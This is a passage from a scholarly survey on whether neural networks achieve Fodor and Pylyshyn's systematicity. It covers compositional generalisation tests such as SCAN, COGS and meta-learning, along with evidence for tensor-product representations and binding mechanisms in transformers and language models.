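Most of the work described above uses Optimality Theory without any network. Prince and Smolensky themselves said that linguists could do this, and they pointed out that linguists had used informal ideas of optimisation before. The theory's success is therefore evidence about networks only to the extent that its principles follow from how networks work.

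Optimality Theory assumes that constraints conflict, that grammatical forms violate some of them, and that stronger constraints prevail. We should expect all of this if a grammar is a network that maximises harmony. But Prince and Smolensky acknowledged that neural computation did not explain strict ranking or why all languages should share the same constraints, the two assumptions that distinguish Optimality Theory from Harmonic Grammar.

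Weights can imitate a ranking as long as the number of violations is limited. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the order is strict if no form violates any constraint more than nine times. Without such a limit, no fixed weights can always reproduce the ranking. Suppose one constraint, with weight 1, penalises each syllable between the main stress and the end of the word, and another, with weight 4.5, requires stress on a heavy syllable. A heavy syllable then attracts stress if at most four syllables follow it, but not if five do. Changing the second weight can move this cutoff to any number of syllables. Legendre, Antonella Sorace and Smolensky argued in the book that human languages do not have such cutoffs, so grammar needs strict ranking.

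Pater was not convinced. Smolensky had added local conjunction to Optimality Theory, which combines two constraints into a new one that a form violates only when it violates both in the same part of a word. In effect, two weak constraints can then jointly defeat a stronger one. Padgett observed in *Constraint Conjunction versus Grounded Constraint Subhierarchies in Optimality Theory* that Prince and Smolensky had set their theory apart from connectionism by denying that violations add up in this way.

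Pater showed that local conjunction can produce the same unlimited variety of stress patterns that had been an objection to weights. It also permits some strange languages that weights exclude. In one, speakers turn *batalak* into "patalak" because a syllable elsewhere in the word ends in a consonant, but leave *batala* unchanged. With weights, "batalak" and "patalak" both incur the penalty for the final *k*, so that penalty can't affect the choice between them.

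Pater concluded that weighted constraints might be restrictive enough to serve as a theory of grammar. They are also closer to actual networks. Researchers had built networks that carry out Harmonic Grammars, including one that divides Berber words into syllables, but they had no general way to build a network guaranteed to obey a strict ranking. Pater described the bridge between networks and grammars as "not yet fully built". If he is right about weights, linguists could do without a method for building strict-ranking networks, but they would lose Tesar and Smolensky's guarantee about learning, which depends on strict ranking.

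## Tests of compositional generalisation, 2018 to 2026

By 2017, neural networks were the best machine translation systems, although nobody had given them a grammar. They had to be handling new sentences, because most sentences occur only once even in a huge collection of text. But they also needed far more examples than people do, and the psychologist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni suspected that they lacked the systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn had described in 1988. Lake and Baroni devised a test that anyone could run, and much of the old argument became a dispute about test scores.

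### A verb learned alone

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the SCAN test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network reads a command in simplified English and must produce the matching sequence of actions.

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| run after walk twice | WALK WALK RUN |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

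SCAN has a finite set of commands built from 13 words. Four verbs (walk, run, look and jump) can stand alone. These four and "turn" can take a direction, left or right, in three ways, as in "jump left", "jump opposite left" and "jump around left". That makes 4 + 5 × 3 × 2 = 34 phrases. Each phrase can occur once, twice or thrice, which makes 102, and "and" or "after" can join any two of these, which brings the total to 102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,910 commands.

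In the best-known experiment, a network trained on the command "jump" on its own and on all the commands that did not contain the word. It then had to carry out the 7,706 longer commands containing "jump", such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni expected people to have no trouble with this. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network, and the best got 1.2% of the commands right.

The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. In training, the networks had seen "turn left" only on its own, but they had often produced the action LTURN in response to other commands, such as "walk left". They had produced JUMP only in response to "jump", much as Marcus's network had only ever produced 0 as its last digit. The networks trained on "turn left" still made odd errors. In a typical run, a network carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

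When training included 8 longer commands with "jump", a network got 38.3% of the others right. This rose to 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had worked out what "twice" does to any verb would not have needed these examples.

Lake and Baroni also tested whether networks could generalise to longer action sequences. They trained the networks on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Telling it how many actions to produce raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early caused only some of the errors. When the test commands were instead a random fifth of the whole set, the best network scored 99.8%.

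### Later scores, and doubts about the tests

Newer designs had the same difficulty. The transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, lets each position in a text use information directly from every other position. *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, a 2019 paper, reports that two transformers scored 0% on SCAN's length test, while an older recurrent design scored about 14%.

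Other researchers built tests closer to natural language. In COGS (2020), a network translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences use familiar words in new roles or structures. According to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026), transformers at first scored 96–99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16–35% on the new ones. PCFG SET, from *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), uses chains of operations on strings.

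Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, used Hadley's three grades of systematicity to judge how demanding each test is.

| Test | What is new | Grade it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random commands | The combination of words | Weak |
| SCAN, longer sequences | The length of the answer | At least quasi |
| SCAN, "jump" | A word that occurred only alone | Strong, but without nesting |
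| PCFG SET, new pairs of operations | Two familiar operations in a row | Weak |
| COGS | Words in new roles, and new structures | Strong |

A test designed to require strong systematicity can still admit shortcuts. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) describes one reason. An action in SCAN depends little on the actions before it, so simple models can do well without composing meanings in any interesting way. COGS has the opposite fault, since some of the failures on it came from its notation. When a revised version, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that did not change their meanings, the same networks did much better on new structures.

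*Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) describes a network that solves SCAN by inferring an explicit grammar from the examples. A classicist has no reason to object, since the grammar is a set of symbolic rules.

Two years later, a language model solved SCAN with no training on it. The method, least-to-most prompting, splits a command into easier ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The model is given eight examples of how to split commands and 14 of how to translate them. It translates the parts in order, starting with the easiest, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports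 99.7% on every version of the test, including the one for length.

With an ordinary prompt, the same model, a version of GPT-3, scored 16.7%. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that some would take such a large difference as a sign that the ability is fragile and not a genuine competence. The prompt that produced the higher score supplies an important part of the solution, because its examples demonstrate how to take a command apart. The higher score shows that the model could follow a decomposition people had shown it, but not that it could find one itself.

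### Practice on many small languages

Lake and Baroni suggested in the SCAN paper that a network might learn general rules if it were trained on many different learning problems governed by similar rules. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) developed this idea into a training method called meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Instead of learning one fixed set of word meanings, as an ordinary network does, a network trained by MLC learns from a stream of small artificial languages in which the same words keep changing their meanings, so memorising the meanings does not help.

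Lake and Baroni trained a small transformer, with about 1.4 million adjustable weights, on 100,000 artificial languages, each with four words for colours and three for functions. For each language, the network received 14 phrases with their translations and had to translate a new phrase. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out each new language from the 14 examples.

They gave the same task to 25 people. In one version of the language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue, and the functions work as follows.

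| Phrase | Meaning | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| dax fep | RED RED RED | Repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN | Puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED | Swaps what comes before it and what comes after |

The phrase "wif blicket dax kiki lug" combines two functions. The part before "kiki" means GREEN RED GREEN, and "kiki" puts the meaning of "lug", BLUE, in front, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

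People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. In about a quarter of their mistakes, they gave one colour for each word, as if none of the words were functions.

The most systematic of ten training runs produced a network that got every answer right when it gave its most probable response. When it instead sampled its responses, it was right 82.4% of the time and made some of the same mistakes as people. Lake and Baroni had included such mistakes in its training at roughly the rate people made them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the network works as people do. A symbolic model with the same biases predicted people's answers about equally well. But in a second task, where people had to guess the meanings of seven phrases without any examples, the network predicted their responses much better than the symbolic model did.

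MLC also greatly reduced errors on some older tests. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate fell from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22%. On the COGS tests that use words in new ways, it fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But networks trained with MLC got every item wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three COGS tests with new sentence structures.

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had "successfully address[ed] Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". They classed the failures on longer and more complex items as failures of productivity, which they considered largely distinct from systematicity. They said that MLC works only if the new language resembles those the network has practised on. They also suggested that children may become systematic through incentive and practice. *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) developed the idea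 of incentive and practice into a general programme for neural networks.

### A hundred random phrases

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, published in June 2026, Goodale and Mascarenhas disputed the claim. They tested the version of the network that generalised best, which had trained only on correct answers. They kept Lake and Baroni's language and examples but generated 100 random new phrases, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

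They then looked closely at one phrase. Suppose that "blue" is a word that occurs only by itself in the examples. Using English words for the functions, the phrase is

red surround blue after blue thrice

"Red surround blue" means RED BLUE RED, and "blue thrice" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. "After" swaps the two parts, so "red surround blue after blue thrice" means BLUE BLUE BLUE RED BLUE RED. The network gave the corresponding answer for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46%. For another 1,045, its answer fit a reading in which "surround" applies to the whole rest of the phrase. The examples don't support that reading, and counting those answers as correct would raise the score to only 70%. In the same languages, the network was right about "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which differs by one word.

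Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the 14 examples might be responsible. When they shuffled the examples, the score rose to 64%, or 86% with the second reading. The fixed order had therefore understated the network's ability, but the rise also shows that the network's answers depended on the order of the examples, which is irrelevant to the language.

The network's accuracy also depended on which colour had appeared only on its own. With the examples in their fixed order, accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 73% and 41%. A tensor product network with exact unbinding would not show this difference.

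Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of "thrice" to other numbers of repetitions. In training, functions had produced between two and eight colours. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, though less reliably as the number grew. It could not learn to repeat a colour once or nine times, and failed even to copy such answers when they were among the examples it was given. New networks trained without functions of length four could not reliably repeat a colour four times, although their training had included lengths three and five.

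### Behaviour and its explanation

Goodale and Mascarenhas's main objection would stand even if the network had made no mistakes. A mind could use a tiny language perfectly by storing every sentence as an unanalysed item in a list, but this would not explain why nobody's list has gaps. Like Fodor and Pylyshyn, they want a mechanism that rules out the gaps, and they complain that Lake and Baroni never say how their training guarantees systematic behaviour, or what explains it when it appears.

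This is a little harsh, because Lake and Baroni do propose a source of systematicity. Practice at combining new words is the kind of developmental account that Chalmers thought connectionists still had to provide. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. On this view, the errors matter to the theoretical question too, because if practice on 100,000 languages leaves a network able to repeat a colour eight times but not nine, then this kind of practice does not reliably produce systematic networks.

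Lake and Baroni could answer that people are not perfectly systematic either, since their participants got almost a fifth of the answers wrong. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new phrases. They strongly suspect that people would do better, and they think those who claim to have met the challenge should test this. Their suspicion is reasonable for the effect of colour, because it is hard to believe that people would do nearly four times worse when the new word means yellow instead of green. It is less clearly reasonable for long phrases with several functions, which people might also get wrong.

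They also reject judging networks by how well they imitate people. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, systematicity is a property of the system that produces the behaviour, so matching people's scores and errors would not explain systematicity.

Vegner and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic behaviour from systematic representations, and illustrate the difference with research on animals. In one task, an animal sees two identical shapes and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Psychologists took success as evidence that the animal understood "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals were only responding to how varied the display was. A network may likewise pass a test of systematicity by using a shortcut.

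Failure is also ambiguous, because a network might have systematic representations but be unable to use them, just as a distracted child may fail to show what she knows. Vegner and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn to examine the network's representations as well as its scores. Goodale and Mascarenhas would also want to know why networks of that kind always have systematic representations, since one network could have them by accident.

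### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 languages Lake and Baroni had held back from training used a combination of function rules that had already occurred there, if we ignore which word has which meaning. The network could often succeed by recognising a familiar set of rules and matching new words to it. In one language, the only example containing the word for "twice" also contained the word for "thrice". The network confused the two and got only 41% of that language's phrases right.

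In November 2026, several of the same researchers published a more controlled study, *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026), in which they trained the transformer again. It scored 95.2% on the 200 held-back languages, but its accuracy fell from 98.4% for two-word phrases to 64.5% for eight-word phrases, although it had been trained on phrases of these lengths.

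They then compared two kinds of new rule. Some rules paired a familiar left side, such as "a colour, the function word, another colour", with a long right side that had occurred in training only with other left sides. The transformer got 95% of these phrases right. Other rules changed something that had been constant in training, such as the position of the function word. On several of these, the transformer and a recurrent network scored between 13% and 45%, although the examples demonstrated the new rules just as often.

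Lake and Baroni had warned that MLC would not extend to forms the network had never practised, so the second result does not contradict them. The next result is harder to reconcile with their claim. Willkomm and colleagues taught the transformer two functions of familiar kinds in the same language, f, which reverses its two arguments, and g, which keeps them in order. They then tested phrases that applied f, g and f again.

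| Phrase | Correct |
|---|---|
| f three times | 100% |
| The inner part of the f–g–f phrase and its outer step, as separate questions | 98.8% (both right) |
| The whole f–g–f phrase | 0% |

About 80% of the wrong answers were what the network would have given if all three functions had been f. The length and rule types were within the training range, and the network reproduced all the examples correctly. A version trained without human mistakes behaved the same way.

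Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network fills practised patterns with new words rather than applying the rules themselves. They add that training on f–g–f phrases would only teach it one more pattern. Their conclusion fits the results better than Lake and Baroni's account does, but they had no data from people on these phrases and did not look inside the network for a grammar.

The test was also demanding because the network had to answer the whole phrase at once, without being able to write down the inner result first. Woydt and colleagues had argued that a systematic learner needs to be able to check and revise its own hypotheses. Language models that work through a problem in steps come closer to this.

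### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models were trained on far more varied data than Lake and Baroni's transformer, but this did not make the early ones systematic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, scored 58% on Lake and Baroni's coloured-circle task.

In *DecompSR* (2025), a model reads how objects are placed relative to one another and works out a relation that the story does not state. With one step of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini both scored 99% in English. When nonsense words replaced the English ones, GPT-4o scored 37% and o4-mini 51%. With five steps, o4-mini scored 65% in English and 34% in nonsense. The prompt included nonsense stories paired with their English equivalents but never translated individual words, so part of the task was to decipher them. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones.

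The newest scores on SCAN and COGS come from small models. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) used versions of Llama and Qwen with 8 billion and 7 billion weights. They first trained the models to imitate correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for the final answer as a whole. The table gives scores for the better of two reward schemes. Its last row covers CFQ, which requires a model to turn questions into database queries.

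| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, with rewards | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

Rewards helped a little on most tests and more on length, but 23.4% on the length test is barely above the 20.8% that a recurrent network reached in the original SCAN experiments. Both models also did worse on "turn left" than the best of those networks. Size and pretraining on large amounts of English were not enough to solve a task whose commands use only 13 different words. GPT-3 had scored 99.7% on the same length test in 2022 by solving each command in steps. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that performance depends heavily on whether a model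 has to produce the whole answer at once.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites work in which larger models and more data led to success on new combinations of tasks, provided that training covered enough of them. It also cites work in which coverage alone was not sufficient.

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, write that current models can solve superhuman tasks but remain unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They try to fix this by changing the harness, the software that decides what text the model receives and what happens to its output. In most harnesses, the model rereads everything it has done so far, and this record grows until it no longer resembles anything in training. Their recursive harness keeps the full text outside the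 model. The model writes a short program that splits the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers.

A 30-billion-weight Qwen model was trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. By itself, the model often did very well on the short tasks but much worse on the long ones. With a recursive harness, its results on the long tasks closely followed its results on the short ones. Some strategies also carried over to new subjects: after training to find texts with similar writing styles, the system was better at finding related mathematics problems.

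A classicist could claim this success, because the program has variables and loops and applies the same operation to every piece whatever the piece contains, which is how Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind should work. The network answers small questions that resemble its training. But the model also wrote the programs itself. It learned through reinforcement learning which decompositions work, and a single decomposition worked for texts of many lengths. The combined system therefore generalises to new combinations, and at least part of that ability belongs to the network. The scores do not show how the network represents the program while writing it.

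## Tensor products in trained networks, 2018 to 2026

A network's test scores do not show how it represents structure, so researchers have looked for tensor products in the activity of trained networks. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (McCoy, Linzen, Smolensky and colleagues, 2018) presents a direct test. The test builds a tensor product that approximates a network's internal representation and substitutes it for the original. If the network still works, the approximation has captured whatever the network uses.

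### Replacing a network's code

They began with recurrent networks that copy sequences of up to six digits. An encoder compresses the digits into one vector, E, and a decoder produces the output from E alone, so E must hold both the digits and their order.

The experimenter chooses a set of roles, such as positions counted from the left, and fits

E ≈ W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i)

The fillers are the digits. Training finds the filler vectors, role vectors and matrix W that bring the two sides closest together. W is included because a network's units need not be arranged as a table of fillers and roles. The experimenter then gives the fitted vectors to the original decoder, with no further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of sequences the decoder still gets right.

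McCoy and colleagues did this for four tasks. Interleaving means taking digits alternately from the two ends of the sequence.

| Task | Position from left | Position from right | Both positions | Neighbouring digits | One role for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

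If every digit has the same role, the code records which digits occur but not their order. That is nearly enough for sorting, but the other tasks depend on order. The networks seem to have encoded order only when the task required it.

The method can also fail. None of the role schemes fitted networks that read and wrote in both directions, though these networks also copied only 83% of sequences correctly. Only roles based on tree positions fitted networks that processed digits in a tree. When the researchers combined different types of encoder and decoder, the decoder largely determined which roles fitted best.

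They then tested four systems that encode English sentences as vectors. They trained classifiers on the real vectors for four standard tasks and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answers for the imitations. On most tasks, giving every word the same role worked as well as any other scheme. Structured roles helped somewhat in judging whether one sentence entails another. For one encoder built on trees, tree roles gave 76% agreement, compared with 58% for a single role. The encoders may have learned little structure because their training tasks didn't require much. Another model had already done well on entailment while ignoring word order.

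### Learning the roles

The researcher has to guess the roles, and for SCAN, the test with commands such as "jump opposite left", none of the guesses worked well. The best, roles based on neighbouring words, reached a substitution accuracy of 44%. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, therefore trained a second network to assign the roles. It could give each word any mixture of 50 roles, but its training favoured one role per word. Substitution accuracy rose to 94.8%.

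The researchers could interpret many of the learned roles. One applied only to the word "and", and another appeared only in commands containing "after". Most of the rest marked a word's place within its part of the command. From these observations they wrote a set of rules that predicted every role correctly in 98.7% of the test commands.

They also edited the code. To turn "jump opposite left" into "jump around left", they subtracted the fitted term for "opposite" in its role and added the term for "around" in the same role:

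E′ = E − W(opposite ⊗ r) + W(around ⊗ r)

The decoder then carried out the new command. It usually did so even after a series of such edits, so it was using the individual parts of the code.

This network was trained on a random sample of SCAN commands, the easy version of the test, and got 98.5% of new commands right. Similar recurrent networks almost always fail on commands that combine "jump" with other words if "jump" appeared only on its own in training. A network can therefore develop a code with parts and roles and still be unable to put a word into a role that the word never filled in training.

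### Tensor products in language models

A transformer produces a separate vector for every word at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, guessed that the vector for a full stop would encode the sentence before it. They studied seven language models, the newer ones with 8 to 27 billion weights and the older ones with fewer. For each, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the sentence from the full stop's vector, then gave that decoder a fitted tensor product instead.

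For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the substitution worked perfectly with roles for subject, verb and object. For more varied sentences, roles based on a word's position in the sequence fitted much better than roles based on grammar.

A new decoder might use information that the language model does not use. The researchers therefore replaced the vectors for the task input at every layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and ran the model to complete the task. The six tasks covered arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and changes to English sentences, such as turning active into passive. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

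The fit required roles designed for each task, and each word's vector also had to include the earlier words. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in a role that means roughly "subject noun, as represented at the verb".

Edits worked here as well. In the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as a modifier of the object and added it as a modifier of the subject. GPT-OSS then usually continued as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. Replacing a word mainly required changing its own vector, but moving a word to a new role also required changing the vectors of other words.

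McCoy and colleagues think these results support Smolensky's position that networks are approximately symbolic. A true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit. Their most surprising evidence comes from the varied sentences, where a decoder trained on GPT-OSS's real full-stop vectors reconstructed 71% of the sentences from those vectors but 96% from the tensor product imitations. The imitations seem to be cleaner versions of a code that the model implements only roughly.

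Alternatively, the language model may need information that fitting removes. Fitting averages over thousands of sentences, so it removes anything that does not vary regularly with words and roles. That material hinders a decoder that only has to list the words, but the language model may use it for other purposes. Edits may also fail because the researchers chose the wrong roles.

Zhang and McCoy measured how much of the code such a fit leaves out. They used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", in which only three words vary. Tensor products explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of three models designed to encode whole texts, and over 60% in those of three language models. With one role per position, a tensor product can only add up separate contributions from the three words. Much of the remaining variation therefore probably depends on particular combinations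 of words, as the pattern for coffee depended on its container in Smolensky's example.

### What a good fit proves

With enough roles, a tensor product can fit almost anything. If every sequence had its own role, the formula could assign any vector to any sequence. Testing on new sequences rules out this trick, but not a less obvious one.

If each filler and each role has its own unit, the tensor product has one unit for each pair, such as "John as agent", and W can map each pair to any vector. The vector for "John as agent" can be unrelated to the one for "John as patient". Such a representation is Fodor and Pylyshyn's list of unrelated features, and it would still score perfectly on new sentences made from familiar pairs.

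McCoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a network whose encoder gave every pair a random vector and added the vectors. The fit was excellent, although the code had no systematic binding. They therefore withheld some pairs while fitting. For example, they might leave out every list with C in third place, then test on lists with C there. The fit to the random code failed this test completely.

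A fit that captured nothing systematic about the withheld pairs could do no better than randomly matching the leftover words to the empty positions. With five withheld pairs, there are 5! = 120 possible matchings, so chance accuracy is below 1%. The fits for three language models initially scored 0%, but they scored 86% to 90% after the researchers added a penalty for using more dimensions than needed. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using these pairs, but when they tested on different pairs, fits to all seven models did far better than chance.

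This is the strongest evidence that language models bind words to roles systematically, because the penalty could not have helped if the models' codes had no regularity. One exception was GPT-OSS's arithmetic, where the fit was not clearly better than guessing. A good fit also does not determine which compact form of the tensor product a network uses, since Plate's holographic codes fit the same formula.

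Work on the board game Othello shows that a good fit can be partly uninformative. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves and found that 192 linear probes, one for each pairing of 64 squares with three possible contents, could read the board from its activity. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced the probes with vectors for squares, vectors for contents and one shared map. When each square's vector had 64 numbers, the new probe was almost the same as the old ones, which is unsurprising because each square can then have its own unit.

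A version with 52 numbers per square still read the board with 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The reduction is evidence of shared structure, though the square vectors are only slightly shorter. The learned square vectors also reflected the rows and columns of the board. Edits based on the tensor product changed the model's moves as intended, but so did edits based on the separate probes.

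Even a systematic code does not fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. The researchers withheld pairs from the fit, but the language models had already seen ordinary words in many roles during training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered. They compare this to a table of word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in training, its vector would be arbitrary, however regular the rest of the table was. This limit would explain why networks can have structured codes and still fail tests such as COGS, which puts known words in new roles.

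### Attention as binding

Most of these networks have no units designed to compute tensor products. Transformers, however, contain an operation that is closely related. In attention, each earlier word supplies a key k_i and a value v_i, and the word that is looking for information supplies a query q. All three are vectors that the network computes with learned weights. In the simplest version, linear attention, the result is the sum of the values, each weighted by the match between its key and the query:

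y = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

Row *a* of the array v ⊗ k contains the numbers v_a k_b. Applying the array to q therefore gives Σ_b v_a k_b q_b = v_a (k · q), which is the same as v(k · q). So we can rewrite the sum as

y = (Σ_i v_i ⊗ k_i) q

The bracketed expression is a tensor product representation with values as fillers and keys as roles. Each new word adds a value-key product to it, and the model uses a query to read from it.

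If the query equals one of the keys, this is Smolensky's approximate unbinding, which recovers that key's value but mixes in other values whose keys overlap with the query. Suppose the values are John and Mary, and their keys are the agent and patient patterns from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The query (1, 0) then returns John with some of Mary mixed in, while using the agent's unbinding vector as the query returns exactly John. A network could learn to produce either query.

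Standard attention reduces the interference in another way. It turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, using an exponential function that exaggerates differences. With the query (10, 0), the matches are 10 and 6, and the weights are

e^10 / (e^10 + e^6) ≈ 0.98 and e^6 / (e^10 + e^6) ≈ 0.02

The result is about (0.98, 0.02, 1), close to John's pattern, (1, 0, 1). Standard attention has to keep every key and value, so its memory use grows with the number of pairs. Linear attention can store everything in one array of fixed size, but the array becomes less accurate as pairs accumulate. McCoy and colleagues credit Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber with connecting transformers' memory to tensor products in 2021.

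The formula shows that transformers can bind, but whether their keys stand for roles such as "agent" depends on what the network learns.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language for manipulating symbols, based on the if-then rules of production systems. A compiler turns any program in this language into a transformer that carries it out exactly, and the paper proves that the language can express any computation. The weights come from the compiler, not from training, so the result shows only what transformers can do, as did Legendre and colleagues' hand-calculated network for passive sentences.

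### Networks with tensor products built in

If networks tend towards tensor products anyway, building them in might help. Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, gave each word a role vector in addition to its key, value and query. After attention has retrieved a vector y, their network multiplies it by the role vector r, number by number:

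output_a = y_a × r_a

Multiplying y and r element by element keeps only the diagonal of the tensor product y ⊗ r, so the result is no longer than y. The network set a new record on a collection of school-style mathematics problems in 56 categories.

*Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) compared a network that used role vectors with a standard transformer. On mixed arithmetic, the network with role vectors was about 83% accurate and the standard transformer about 61%. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from the role vectors, because the network that used them also had more weights (49 million against 44 million) and trained for more steps (1.7 million against 700,000).

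A cleaner case is *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019), which describes a network that reads a mathematics problem and writes a list of operations, such as adding two of its numbers. The network uses tensor-product binding in its encoder and unbinding in its decoder. Replacing either half with a standard recurrent network removed part of the performance gain.

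The largest gains came from a network with much more structure. The tree network that Soulos and colleagues published in 2023 has a memory for trees, and the three basic tree operations are built in. At each step, it computes all three and adds the results in proportions that it learns to choose. Because these proportions vary smoothly, back-propagation can adjust them. On artificial tasks that required generalising beyond the training examples, the network got 100% right, while the transformers and recurrent networks it was compared with got less than 30%.

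With the exact tensor product, the network had to store and apply a large matrix for each tree operation. *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* replaces the matrices with arithmetic on position numbers. We can write each position in binary as the steps from the root, using 0 for left and 1 for right, with the first step at the end and an extra 1 in front. In the tree [loves [John Mary]], "loves" is at 10, John at 101 and Mary at 111. To take the right branch, we keep the numbers that end in 1 and delete that digit. John moves to 10 and Mary to 11, the left and right positions of the new tree.

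A classicist would welcome these results, because the operations are the same ones that Lisp uses and the network learns only when to apply them. They show that a neural network can learn to use symbolic operations by ordinary training, but not that it can discover them. The method suits tasks that turn one tree into another, but most text does not come with trees.

### How language models keep track of what belongs to what

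Reading a sentence such as "The square is green and the circle is blue" requires temporarily binding each shape to its colour. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models mark each pair by adding the same vector, called a binding ID, to their representations of both members. "Square" and "green" share one binding ID, and "circle" and "blue" share another. This held for every sufficiently large model in the two families they studied. Binding IDs that lie close together are harder for the model to tell apart.

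This mechanism uses addition instead of multiplication, but it avoids the binding problem because each word keeps its own vector, so the tag for the first pair never mixes with the second pair's colour. Tesar and Smolensky had described synchronous firing in nearly the same way, with moments in time in place of word positions. Under their analysis, a transformer's tagged words are the fillers and the word positions are the roles, so the whole state is still a tensor product.

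Later work found that models do not rely on tags alone. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten binding tasks. The models often find an answer by its place in the order of pairs. This works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text, but the position signal is less precise in the middle. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) reports the same weakness in a small Gemma model. A code would produce this weakness if its role vectors for neighbouring positions overlapped heavily, with greater overlap in the middle.

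The models make up for it with other cues. Asked which box the jam is in, a model can look for the box mentioned with the jam. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) located this cue and the cue based on order in separate parts of the keys and queries that attention uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a third cue, a pointer that leads directly to the answer. A single binding rule applied to every filler, as in Smolensky's design, does not describe this mixture well.

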